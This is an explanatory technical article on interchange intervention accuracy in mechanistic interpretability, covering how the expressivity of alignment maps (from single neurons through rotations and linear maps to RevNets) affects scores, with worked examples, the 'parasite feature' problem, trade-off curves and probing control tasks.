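# Trade-off curves between alignment map expressivity and interchange intervention accuracy

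## What does interchange intervention accuracy measure, and what is an alignment map?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a metric from mechanistic interpretability that measures, from 0 to 100%, how well a simple algorithm describes the inner workings of a neural network. To compute it, researchers move part of the network's internal state from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score can depend heavily on how they divide the internal state into parts, so some researchers now report IIA as a curve over several ways of dividing it.

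### One task, three algorithms

The standard test case is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the correct output is the truth value of

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4),$$

so the answer is True when both pairs match or neither does. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True; (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists have long used the task to test relational reasoning. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, brought it to neural networks of the kind discussed here, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reused it. In the 2025 version each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network reads 16 numbers. It is a small feed-forward network with three layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into 16 new ones. The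 16 numbers at a given layer are the network's hidden state there, and each position in the list is a neuron.

After training, the network solves the task almost perfectly. That leaves open how it does so, and reading the weights does not help. Three candidate algorithms are on the table:

- Both equality relations: compute whether $x_1 = x_2$, compute whether $x_3 = x_4$, then compare the two answers.
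- Left equality relation: compute only whether $x_1 = x_2$, then do everything else in one final step.
- Identity of first argument: copy $x_1$ into a variable and do all the work in the final step.

All three give the right answer on every input, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. They differ only in the intermediate quantities they compute, called high-level variables, such as whether the first two items are equal.

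### Agreement under intervention

Causal abstraction is the idea that an algorithm describes a network when the two respond alike to interference. If a researcher reaches into the algorithm and forces the variable "the first two items are equal" to False, the output changes in a known way. If the network implements that algorithm, some matching interference with its hidden state should change its output in the same way. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

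$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network (the low-level model), $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm (the high-level model), $I \leftarrow i$ is an intervention that sets some internal quantities $I$ to the values $i$, and $\tau$ translates network states into algorithm states. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

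Several closely related versions of this definition exist, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have not agreed on which one suits which situation. For neural networks, researchers mostly use a weak, convenient version. Testing every possible setting of a hidden state is infeasible, so they use only settings that the network itself produces on some real input. Interventions that use these settings are called interchange interventions.

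### One interchange intervention, step by step

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The network runs on the base, and the source supplies the value of one variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a version of the task with shapes as objects, where the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle).

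We first intervene on the algorithm, because its behaviour is fully known. The algorithm in this example computes both equality relations and outputs whether they agree. On the base, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the output is False. On the source, only the right pair matches, so the output is also False. We then run the algorithm on the base but overwrite its left variable with the source's value. Both variables are now False, so they agree and the output is True. Neither input gives True by itself, so this pair is a useful test: a network cannot get it right by repeating its output for the base or copying its output for the source.

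To do the same thing in the network, the researcher must know where the hidden state encodes the left variable. The alignment map, written $\phi$, specifies this. It is an invertible function that converts the hidden state into a list of numbers of the same length. The list has one block for each high-level variable and usually some left-over coordinates that belong to none.

1. Run the network on the source up to the chosen layer and record the hidden state $h_s$.
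2. Run it on the base up to the same layer and record $h_b$.
3. Apply the map to both, giving $\phi(h_s)$ and $\phi(h_b)$.
4. In $\phi(h_b)$, overwrite the left variable's block with the same block from $\phi(h_s)$. Leave every other coordinate alone.
5. Apply the inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the edited list back into an ordinary hidden state.
6. Put that state into the network and finish the forward pass from there.
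7. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer, here True.

Invertibility matters in step 5 because, without the swap, $\phi^{-1}(\phi(h_b))$ is just $h_b$ and the network's output stays the same. Any change in the output therefore comes from the swapped block.

### From one swap to a score

IIA is the share of such swaps on which network and algorithm agree. For a set $D$ of base–source pairs,

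$$\mathrm{IIA}(\phi) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_\phi(b,s) = \mathcal{H}(b,s)\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\phi(b,s)$ is the network's output after the swap, $\mathcal{H}(b,s)$ is the algorithm's, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If every source is the same as its base, the swap does nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

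With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so a swap of one variable has 6,561 base–source pairs. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the both-equalities algorithm and checked by computer that the two agree on every pair. When inputs are continuous, researchers can't list every pair, so they test a sample.

Accuracy is low, for example, if the block assigned to the left variable has no influence on the output, because the network then gives the same answer as it did for the base, whatever the source.

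| Base | Source | Algorithm after the left swap | Network with an inert block | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | True | False | no |
| pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | triangle, triangle, square, pentagon | False | False | yes |
| square, square, pentagon, pentagon | pentagon, triangle, square, square | False | True | no |
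| square, triangle, pentagon, triangle | triangle, pentagon, square, square | True | True | yes |

That is two out of four, or 50%. An inert block matches exactly when base and source share the same left value, so it scores about 50% on an evenly split test set. A score of 60% on this task is therefore only about 10 points better than a useless map's.

### The same network under two maps

Geiger and colleagues give an even smaller network, with two inputs and two hidden neurons, in which the effect of the map can be checked by hand. The task is logical AND on inputs that are 0 or 1. The hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees:

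$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ,$$

and the output is True when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8 > 0$. This gets all four inputs right. The candidate algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second input in another, then takes their AND.

The obvious alignment pairs neuron 1 with the first variable and neuron 2 with the second. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the first variable makes the algorithm compute 1 AND 1, which is True. In the network, neuron 1 takes the source's value of 0.60 and neuron 2 keeps the base's 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the output is False. This is the only one of the sixteen possible base–source pairs that fails, so the IIA for this variable is 15/16, about 94%.

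If the alignment map instead rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees before the swap, the two new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), the hidden state that the input (1, 1) produces. The output is 0.08, which is True, and the IIA is 16/16.

Both tests used the same network and algorithm. The first test failed because it mapped each variable to a single neuron, while the network spreads each variable over both neurons.

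### Searching for the map

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Before 2023, researchers mostly searched by brute force over groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation by gradient descent instead. It is called "distributed" because a variable's value may be spread over many neurons.

DAS needs a training set, and the algorithm supplies the labels. Each example consists of a base, one or more sources, a choice of which variables to swap, and the output $y$ that the algorithm gives after the swap. For hierarchical equality Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 such examples for training and 19,200 for testing. When the algorithm has two variables, some examples swap one of them and others swap both, each from its own source. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output after the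 swap and the algorithm's answer:

$$\mathcal{L}oss(\phi) = -\sum_{(b,s,y)} \log p_\phi(y \mid b, s),$$

where $p_\phi(y \mid b,s)$ is the probability that the network gives to $y$ after the swap. The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Gradient descent adjusts only the map, so that the swaps come to have the effect the algorithm predicts.

The researcher fixes the layer and the partition into blocks before the search. The partition sets how many coordinates each variable gets, which is the intervention size. In a layer of 16 neurons, an intervention size of 2 for each of two equality variables leaves 12 coordinates untouched, while a size of 8 leaves none. It does not matter which positions the researcher assigns to each variable, because a rotation can map any direction of the hidden state to any position. The size does matter, and finding a good one requires rerunning the search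 for each candidate.

The loss also depends only on the final output, so DAS never directly checks that the "left equality" block encodes anything a person would recognise as left equality. Sutter and colleagues point out that in DAS, a low loss counts as sufficient evidence that the algorithm describes the network. Whether it is sufficient depends on how flexible the alignment map is.

### Three views of how networks store information

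That freedom depends on one's hypothesis about encoding. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three such hypotheses and pair each with a map class, the set of alignment maps the search may choose from.

| Hypothesis | Where a variable's value sits | Map class |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged bases | in particular neurons | the identity map, $\phi(h) = h$, with a search over which neurons go in which block |
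| Linear representation | in a linear subspace, meaning a set of directions that may cut across many neurons | orthogonal maps, $\phi(h) = Wh$, where $W$ is a rotation or reflection |
| Non-linear representation | anywhere, in any curved or tangled form | flexible invertible networks, in their case reversible residual networks (RevNets) |

The identity map has nothing to train, so Sutter and colleagues add neurons to the blocks one at a time, each time choosing the neuron that lowers the loss most. An orthogonal map can do everything this search can, since regrouping neurons is an orthogonal operation. A RevNet is a neural network whose layers can be run backwards exactly. It can transform the hidden state nonlinearly as well as rotate it, and adding layers or width allows more complex nonlinear transformations.

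Each hypothesis has some evidence. Researchers found single neurons that track a meaningful feature in language models as early as 2015, and much of the work on reading or erasing concepts in language models relies on linear subspaces. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues cites "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as evidence for the non-linear hypothesis. No rotation can separate these representations into distinct blocks.

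The 2023 paper that introduced DAS acknowledged that an orthogonal map would give imperfect IIA if a variable were stored non-linearly. It suggested that this was unlikely because of the linear connections inside neural networks, and that non-linear maps would be hard to find in practice. By 2025, several of the researchers who had worked on it worried that the linear hypothesis was too restrictive to build into the theory. They preferred to leave the choice of units open and treat any particular choice as an empirical claim that experiments could refute.

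Leaving it open makes IIA harder to interpret. The IIA that a paper reports belongs to the best map the search found within some class. Widening the class cannot lower the best available score, because the wider class still contains every map in the smaller one. An IIA of 95% with single neurons therefore supports a strong claim about where a network keeps its variables, while 95% with a large RevNet may be due more to the RevNet than to the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly. Their formal definition therefore says that an algorithm abstracts a network relative to a family of maps $\mathcal{V}$. Without knowing $\mathcal{V}$, a reader cannot tell whether a reported IIA is due to the network or the map.

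## What does each step up in expressivity allow the map to do?

The map class determines where an interchange intervention can move the base's hidden state. A researcher may need a wider class to describe the network correctly, but that class may also contain maps that produce the algorithm's answers even when the network does not implement the algorithm.

### Five map classes

Geiger and colleagues defined their interventions for any invertible function, but in DAS they searched only over orthogonal matrices. Between orthogonal maps and RevNets lie two wider linear classes that other researchers have since tried:

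- **Rotation+linear maps.** Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, rotate the whole hidden state and then apply a small invertible matrix to the first few coordinates, leaving the rest alone. They use a 2×2 matrix.
- **Invertible linear maps**, $\phi(h) = Ah$ for any invertible matrix $A$. These can stretch and skew the hidden state as well as rotate it.

The five classes of alignment map range from the identity map, the least expressive, to RevNets, the most expressive. The second, third and fourth classes each contain the one before.

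### Reading one direction and writing another

A short formula describes what any linear map does when the researcher swaps a single coordinate. Let $q$ be the first row of $A$ and $p$ the first column of $A^{-1}$. The first coordinate of $\phi(h)$ is then $q \cdot h$. Swapping it replaces $q \cdot h_b$ with $q \cdot h_s$ and leaves the other coordinates as they were, so the edited list is

$$\phi(h_b) + \big(q \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, e_1, \qquad e_1 = (1, 0, \dots, 0).$$

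Applying $A^{-1}$ turns $\phi(h_b)$ back into $h_b$ and $e_1$ into $p$, which gives

$$h' = h_b + p\,\big(q \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big).$$

The scalar $q \cdot (h_s - h_b)$ is the difference between source and base along $q$. The swap adds $p$ times this number to the base's hidden state, so it reads along $q$ and writes along $p$. Because $AA^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, $q \cdot p = 1$.

The inverse of an orthogonal map is its transpose, so the first column of $W^{-1}$ equals the first row of $W$. That means $p = q$, and since $q \cdot p = 1$, $q$ is a unit vector. An orthogonal swap can therefore write only along the direction it reads, and the change it makes is never longer than the difference between source and base. Allowing reflections as well as rotations makes no difference here, because flipping the sign of $q$ also flips the sign of $p$ and the two signs cancel.

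With an invertible linear map, the read direction $q$ and the write direction $p$ only have to satisfy $q \cdot p = 1$. This freedom can help when a network stores quantities along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose $h = x_1(1, 0) + x_2(0.6, 0.8)$. To transfer $x_1$ alone, a swap has to write along $(1, 0)$ and ignore any difference in $x_2$. An invertible linear map can do this with $p = (1, 0)$ and $q = (1, -0.75)$, since $q \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = 0$. A rotation that writes along $(1, 0)$ must also read along $(1, 0)$, so it transfers 0.6 times any difference in $x_2$ as well.

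The same freedom lets a swap lengthen a difference by a factor of up to $|p||q|$. This maximum equals $1/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $p$ and $q$. It is 1 for a rotation and grows without limit as $p$ and $q$ approach a right angle.

| Map class | Read direction $q$ and write direction $p$ in a one-coordinate swap |
|---|---|
| Identity | $p = q$ = a single neuron |
| Orthogonal | $p = q$ = any unit vector |
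| Rotation+linear, 2×2 block | any $p$ and $q$ with $q \cdot p = 1$ |
| Any invertible linear | any $p$ and $q$ with $q \cdot p = 1$ |
| RevNet | no fixed directions |

The third and fourth rows are the same. Any $p$ and $q$ lie in a common plane, and a rotation can turn that plane into the first two coordinates. If $q$ is then $(a, b)$ and $p$ is $(c, d)$, the block

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ -d & c \end{pmatrix}$$

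has determinant $ac + bd = 1$, its first row is $q$, and the first column of its inverse is $p$. Sutter and colleagues describe rotation+linear as only marginally more expressive than rotation, and for the hidden state as a whole that is fair, since the block touches two coordinates out of hundreds or thousands. For one-coordinate swaps, though, the small block already gives everything that the full linear class can give. In a layer of 16 neurons, choosing a one-coordinate swap means choosing 15 numbers within the orthogonal class and 30 within either of the two wider linear classes.

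### A false algorithm on four pairs

The 2026 paper opens with a thought experiment in which someone adds one neuron to an English language model. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject, and nothing later in the network uses it. A two-coordinate version is small enough to work through by hand.

Let the first coordinate of the hidden state be the unused gender neuron, with −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The second coordinate decides the verb. If it is above 0 the network outputs a plural verb, and otherwise a singular one. Every subject is a single person, so the second coordinate is −1 in both cases:

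$$h_M = (-1, -1), \qquad h_F = (1, -1).$$

The algorithm under test has one variable, the subject's gender, and gives feminine subjects plural verbs. This rule is wrong for English, and it doesn't describe this network, which outputs a singular verb for both inputs. The two inputs make four base–source pairs, and in each pair the algorithm's answer after the swap depends only on the source.

**Neuron swaps.** Swapping the first neuron doesn't affect the output because the network ignores its value, and swapping the second replaces −1 with −1. The output is therefore always singular, which matches the algorithm on the two pairs with a masculine source, so the score is 2/4.

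**Rotations.** Let $p = q = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The difference between a feminine source and a masculine base is $(2, 0)$, so the swap moves the second coordinate to

$$-1 + 2\cos\theta\sin\theta = -1 + \sin 2\theta.$$

This is at most 0, which it reaches at 45 degrees. The network needs a value above 0, so the verb stays singular. With a feminine base and a masculine source, the second coordinate becomes $-1 - \sin 2\theta$, which is also never above 0. Every rotation therefore scores 2/4.

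**An invertible linear map.** Take $q = (1, 1)$ and $p = (0, 1)$, which satisfy $q \cdot p = 1$. One map with these directions is

$$\phi(h) = (h_1 + h_2,\; h_1), \qquad \phi^{-1}(u, v) = (v,\; u - v).$$

The map sends the masculine state to $(-2, -1)$ and the feminine state to $(0, 1)$. With a masculine base and a feminine source, the swap produces $(0, -1)$, which the inverse map turns into the hidden state $(-1, 1)$. The second coordinate is above 0 and the verb is plural, as the algorithm requires. With a feminine base and a masculine source, the swap produces $(-2, 1)$, which becomes $(1, -3)$, and the verb is singular, which is also correct. The score is 3/4.

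The table gives the second coordinate after each swap, with the resulting verb.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | First neuron | 45° rotation | $q = (1,1)$, $p = (0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | masculine | singular | −1, singular | −1, singular | −1, singular |
| masculine | feminine | plural | −1, singular | 0, singular | 1, plural |
| feminine | masculine | singular | −1, singular | −2, singular | −3, singular |
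| feminine | feminine | plural | −1, singular | −1, singular | −1, singular |
| **Score** | | | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

The linear map can flip the verb and a rotation can't, because the swap must raise the second coordinate by more than 1. The swap raises it by $2q_1p_2$. For a rotation, $q_1p_2$ is at most 1/2, so the increase is at most 1. For a linear map, the increase has no limit, since $q = (a, 1)$ and $p = (0, 1)$ give an increase of $2a$ for any $a$.

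Invertibility does require $q \cdot p$ to be nonzero, so a swap cannot read gender alone, $(1, 0)$, and write the verb alone, $(0, 1)$. Here $q$ must include some of the verb coordinate, but this has no effect on the swap in this example because both inputs have the same verb coordinate.

Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" for a variable of this kind, in which the alignment map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that such maps exist within the linear class under fairly general conditions, and they have also found them in trained language models. One of the conditions limits how much a swap can amplify differences between hidden states. In a real network, two feminine subjects have slightly different hidden states, and a swap that magnifies the difference between genders also magnifies the differences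 within each gender. If the differences within a gender are too large, swaps between two subjects of that gender start changing verbs that should stay the same.

Whether rotations fail here depends on the states' exact coordinates. If both states start with a second coordinate of −0.9 instead of −1, the 45-degree rotation moves a masculine base with a feminine source to $-0.9 + 1 = 0.1$, and the verb becomes plural. A feminine base with a masculine source goes to −1.9 and stays singular. The rotation now gets both cross-gender pairs right and scores 3/4, the same as the linear map. A rotation can do this whenever half the distance between the genders is greater than the distance from the states to the verb boundary. The network does not use gender any more with −0.9 than with −1. Restricting the search to rotations therefore makes spurious fits rarer but does not rule them out. The 2026 paper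 also proves a version of its theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

### One RevNet layer

A linear map reads along the same straight direction wherever the hidden state happens to be. A RevNet does not have to. Gomez and colleagues designed the architecture in 2017 so that they could train networks without storing activations. A layer splits the hidden state into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and uses two small neural networks, $F$ and $G$:

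$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u').$$

To invert the layer, undo the two additions in reverse order:

$$v = v' - G(u'), \qquad u = u' - F(v).$$

Each step subtracts exactly what the forward pass added, so $F$ and $G$ never need to be inverted. They can be any functions, including ones that send many inputs to the same output.

The linear map from the gender example is already a layer of this kind. Let $u$ be the gender coordinate and $v$ the verb coordinate, set $F$ to zero, and let $G(t) = t$. Then $v' = v + u$, and swapping $v'$ is the swap with $q = (1, 1)$ and $p = (0, 1)$. For any other $G$, swapping $v'$ gives the base a new verb coordinate of

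$$v_s + G(u_s) - G(u_b).$$

The swap still writes into the verb coordinate, but it now reads gender through whatever curve $G$ happens to be.

This matters when no straight line separates the classes. In a modified example, masculine subjects have gender coordinate 0, feminine subjects have either 1 (state $F_+$) or −1 (state $F_-$), and the verb coordinate is −1 for everyone. A one-coordinate linear swap moves the verb coordinate by some multiple $t$ of the difference in gender coordinate. With a masculine base and source $F_+$, the result is $-1 + t$, and the algorithm requires a plural. With base $F_-$ and a masculine source, the result is also $-1 + t$, but the algorithm requires a singular, so one of the two must be wrong. The other two cross-gender pairs both give $-1 - t$ and conflict in the same way. A linear swap therefore scores exactly 2/4 on the four pairs for any $t$.

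A RevNet layer with $G(t) = 2|t|$ scores 4/4. Either feminine source raises a masculine base to $-1 + 2 - 0 = 1$, which gives a plural, and a masculine source lowers either feminine base to $-1 + 0 - 2 = -3$, which gives a singular. This $G$ needs only two hidden units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

The extra freedom also has legitimate uses here. Researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and Sutter and colleagues cited both results in 2025 as evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly. A linear map may miss such a variable even if the network uses it.

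Small RevNets are not strictly more expressive than orthogonal maps. In a single layer, the coefficient of $u$ in $u'$ is always 1, so it cannot reproduce a 45-degree rotation. A deep enough stack of wide enough layers can reproduce any rotation.

### With no limit on the map, any algorithm fits

The step beyond RevNets allows the map to be any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in Theorem 1 that, under five assumptions, any algorithm then fits any network perfectly.

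1. **Countable inputs.** One could list all possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, because there are only finitely many strings of each length, and of digital images. It is not true of the hierarchical equality task if its inputs are arbitrary real numbers.
2. **Injectivity.** Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input. The paper proves that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights. Other networks can violate it, although the researchers observed no collisions in the small networks they trained.
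3. **Strict surjectivity.** At every layer, for each possible output there is some hidden state that makes the network choose it without a tie. Language models with very large vocabularies can break this in theory, because their final layer may be unable to rank some tokens first. Earlier work found that this seldom happens in practice.
4. **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
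5. **The network solves the task.** Without any intervention, it gives the right output on every input.

The proof builds the map one network layer at a time. At a layer that holds one of the algorithm's variables, the construction has three steps.

First, the map handles the hidden states that the network produces without intervention. The inputs are countable, so these states are too. The map gives each state a list of coordinates so that no two states share a value in any position, which is always possible because there are uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate then identifies the input completely, so the block assigned to "the first two items are equal" contains that fact, along with everything else about the input.

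Second, it considers the lists that swaps create, each with one block from the source and the rest from the base. There are countably many of these too. Each one identifies both its base and its source, so it also determines the answer the algorithm would give.

Third, the construction chooses the hidden state that each new list maps to under the inverse map. By assumption 3, some hidden state produces the required answer. Networks are continuous, so all states sufficiently close to that one produce the same answer, and there are uncountably many of them. The network produces only countably many hidden states by itself, so uncountably many of these nearby states are unused. The construction assigns a different unused state to each list, then extends the map to the rest of the space.

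The gender example shows that this depends little on the network. The map can send the masculine state to $(1, 1)$ and the feminine state to $(2, 2)$, with the first coordinate representing gender. A masculine base with a feminine source then produces $(2, 1)$, which the inverse map can send to the hidden state $(0, 5)$, where the verb is plural. A feminine base with a masculine source produces $(1, 2)$, which can go to $(0, -5)$, where the verb is singular. Both cross-gender pairs are now correct. Swapping the two hidden states makes the same pairs correct for the opposite algorithm, in which masculine subjects take plural verbs.

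A linear map cannot act as a lookup table in this way. Once $p$ and $q$ are fixed, the formula for $h'$ determines the result of every swap, so in a layer of 16 neurons, the same 30 numbers have to work for all the pairs. Sutter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the problem does not arise if the maps are restricted to, for example, linear functions. That is right about fitting *any* algorithm to *any* network, but the 3/4 score above and their own 2026 results show that a linear map can still fit *some* algorithms that the network does not implement.

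### Swapping an input with itself

The lookup table for the gender example scores 3/4, the same as the linear map, and no invertible map can do better. The pair with a feminine base and a feminine source always fails. Under any map, this self-swap does not change the network's output, which is singular where the algorithm requires a plural.

The theorem needs its fifth assumption because perfect agreement on every pair is possible only if the network gives the algorithm's answer when nobody intervenes. In the proof, this assumption establishes the base case of the induction, where there are no interventions.

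The researchers defend the fifth assumption on the ground that nobody would want to analyse a network that fails its task. Yet they analysed such networks, including untrained ones, and reported IIA near 100% for some of them. The construction explains how such scores are possible. Every coordinate identifies its input, so a swap between two different inputs always creates a list that no input produces, and the map can send that list anywhere. The map cannot fix the output of a self-swap, where an input is swapped with itself. Self-swaps make up half of all pairs when there are two inputs but only one in 1,000 when there are 1,000, so a network that gets every input wrong could still reach an IIA of 99.9%. Dropping the fifth assumption therefore barely lowers IIA unless the test set contains many self-swaps.

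### Existence without learnability

Theorem 1 proves that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent would find it or that a RevNet of any particular size could represent it. The construction needs every hidden state that the network can produce and exact knowledge of how the network responds to each possible replacement. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The entry for one pair of inputs carries no information about the entry for another, so a map built from a sample of pairs would not generalise to new ones. The construction can also send neighbouring lists to distant hidden states, while a RevNet made of ordinary network layers is continuous and can only approximate such jumps.

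The proof also relies on activations being real numbers. A hidden state on a computer can take only finitely many values, so the argument from uncountably many free states holds only for an idealised network. This probably makes little practical difference for large models, because the number of representable states is enormous.

The theorem therefore does not predict that trained maps will generalise to new inputs, which is the result that makes the theorem worrying in practice. A RevNet trained on a limited set of pairs has no lookup entries for inputs it has never seen, yet the trained maps often scored well on held-out data. The researchers list the cause as an open question. The maps may pick up real regularities in the hidden states, including some that the network never uses, as the linear map did with the gender neuron.

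## How is a trade-off curve built, and what goes on its axes?

A trade-off curve shows the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each of a series of map classes, ordered from least to most expressive. The vertical axis shows IIA on held-out interventions and the horizontal axis shows expressivity. Researchers can measure expressivity in several ways, and IIA also depends on several other settings.

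### The ideal curve

Fix the network, the algorithm, the layer and the partition into blocks. Then choose a distribution $P$ over interventions, meaning a rule for drawing a base, the sources and the variables to swap. Let $\mathrm{IIA}_P(\phi)$ be the probability that network and algorithm agree on an intervention drawn from $P$. Take a series of map classes $\mathcal{V}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{V}_2 \subseteq \dots \subseteq \mathcal{V}_K$, each of which contains the one before. The ideal curve gives the best score attainable in each class:

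$$C^*(k) = \sup_{\phi \in \mathcal{V}_k} \mathrm{IIA}_P(\phi).$$

The symbol sup means the least upper bound, which is the highest score when the set of interventions is finite. The curve cannot fall as the class widens, because a wider class contains every map in the narrower one.

The first gender example has four base–source pairs. Its ideal curve is 2/4 for the identity map and orthogonal maps, and 3/4 for both wider linear classes. It stays at 3/4 even when the map can be any invertible function, so an ideal curve can level off below 100%.

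### Why a measured curve can fall

Nobody can compute the ideal curve for a real network, since that would mean checking every map in each class. Researchers instead train one map $\hat\phi_k$ per class with DAS and plot its IIA on a separate test set:

$$\hat{C}(k) = \mathrm{IIA}_{D_{\text{test}}}(\hat\phi_k).$$

This measured curve can fall where the ideal curve cannot.

One cause is overfitting. An orthogonal matrix acting on a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free parameters, and the training set may be far smaller. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic, using a variant of DAS that also learns the intervention size. They trained a map for each of two versions of a model, with 1,024 training pairs, 256 tuning pairs and 64 held-out pairs. Neither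 map transferred reliably to the held-out problems. Overfitting would explain this, but it is also possible that the network doesn't store the carry in any linear subspace at the places they searched.

Gradient descent may also stop at a poor map in the wider class even though that class contains a good one. To guard against this, a researcher can start each search from the best map found in the previous class, then keep either the starting map or the trained map, whichever scores higher on tuning data.

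A successful search can lower IIA too, because DAS minimises cross-entropy and raises IIA only indirectly. Suppose one map gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on each of ten swaps between two possible outputs. Its IIA is 100% and its total loss is 5.98. Another map gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine swaps and 0.2 on the tenth. Its IIA is 90%, but its loss is 1.70, so DAS selects it. If only the wider class contains the second map, the curve falls between the narrower class and the wider one.

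Some classes are also not nested, so even the ideal scores can fall from one to the next. For example, a one-layer RevNet cannot reproduce a 45-degree rotation, so switching from orthogonal maps to one-layer RevNets adds some maps and removes others. Putting an orthogonal map in front of the RevNet restores the nesting, because $F$ and $G$ can output zero, which leaves only the orthogonal map. Adding layers to a RevNet of fixed width also keeps the classes nested, because $F$ and $G$ in the extra layers can output zero.

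Finally, a small drop in IIA may be noise. If the true IIA is 80%, a test on 64 independent pairs has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With the 19,200 test examples that Geiger and colleagues used for hierarchical equality, the standard error is about 0.3 points.

### Counting what a swap can use

The safest horizontal axis is an ordered list of nested classes of alignment maps. Each class contains the one before it, so the order requires no measurement of expressivity. However, the list does not define distances between classes, so the slope between two classes depends on how far apart the researcher draws them. It also cannot rank two classes when neither contains the other, as with eight narrow RevNet layers and one very wide layer.

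Counting parameters gives a numerical axis, but many of a map's parameters may have no effect on the swap. For example, rotating the coordinates within a block changes the map but not the swap. The result of swapping one block of $m$ coordinates in a layer of $d$ neurons depends on $m(d-m)$ numbers for an orthogonal map and $2m(d-m)$ for an invertible linear map. The table gives the counts for 16 neurons.

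| Map class | Free numbers in the map | Numbers that affect a 1-coordinate swap | Numbers that affect an 8-coordinate swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 120 | 15 | 64 |
| Rotation+linear, 2×2 block | 123 | 30 | 64 |
| Any invertible linear | 256 | 30 | 128 |

The rotation+linear row shows that a class's expressivity can depend on the intervention size. If the swap covers one coordinate, the 2×2 matrix mixes a swapped coordinate with an unswapped one, which makes the class as expressive as the full linear class. If the swap covers the first eight coordinates, the matrix mixes two swapped coordinates, so the inverse map undoes the mixing and the class can do no more than a rotation.

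Parameter counts can also put classes in the wrong order. If $F$ and $G$ each have one hidden layer of 16 units, a single RevNet layer on 16 neurons has 560 parameters, more than twice as many as a full linear map. Yet the linear map can reproduce any rotation, which the RevNet layer cannot. RevNet depth and width each order RevNets sensibly when the other is held fixed, but they don't put RevNets and linear maps on a common scale.

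Rank and norm, two standard measures of a matrix's size, don't work directly on alignment maps. An invertible matrix always has full rank, and the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, equals $d$ for every orthogonal matrix. They are more useful when applied to the swap itself. The matrix $pq^\top$, which determines a one-coordinate linear swap, has rank 1 and nuclear norm $|p||q|$, the swap's maximum amplification. Capping this norm gives a continuous axis from rotations (a cap of 1) to all invertible linear maps (no cap). In the first gender example, the best score rises from 2/4 to 3/4 as soon as the cap exceeds 1. The axis doesn't extend to RevNets, which have no fixed $p$ and $q$.

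### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers had already faced the same problem in probing, where they train a classifier (a probe) to read a property from a network's hidden states. A probe may identify parts of speech accurately because the hidden states encode them, or because it learned them from its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separated the two explanations by giving the probe a second task that it could solve only by memorising.

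They assigned each word $v$ in the vocabulary a random tag $C(v)$, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The correct output for a sentence was then

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)),$$

and they defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On hidden states from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The more expressive probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and cost almost no accuracy.

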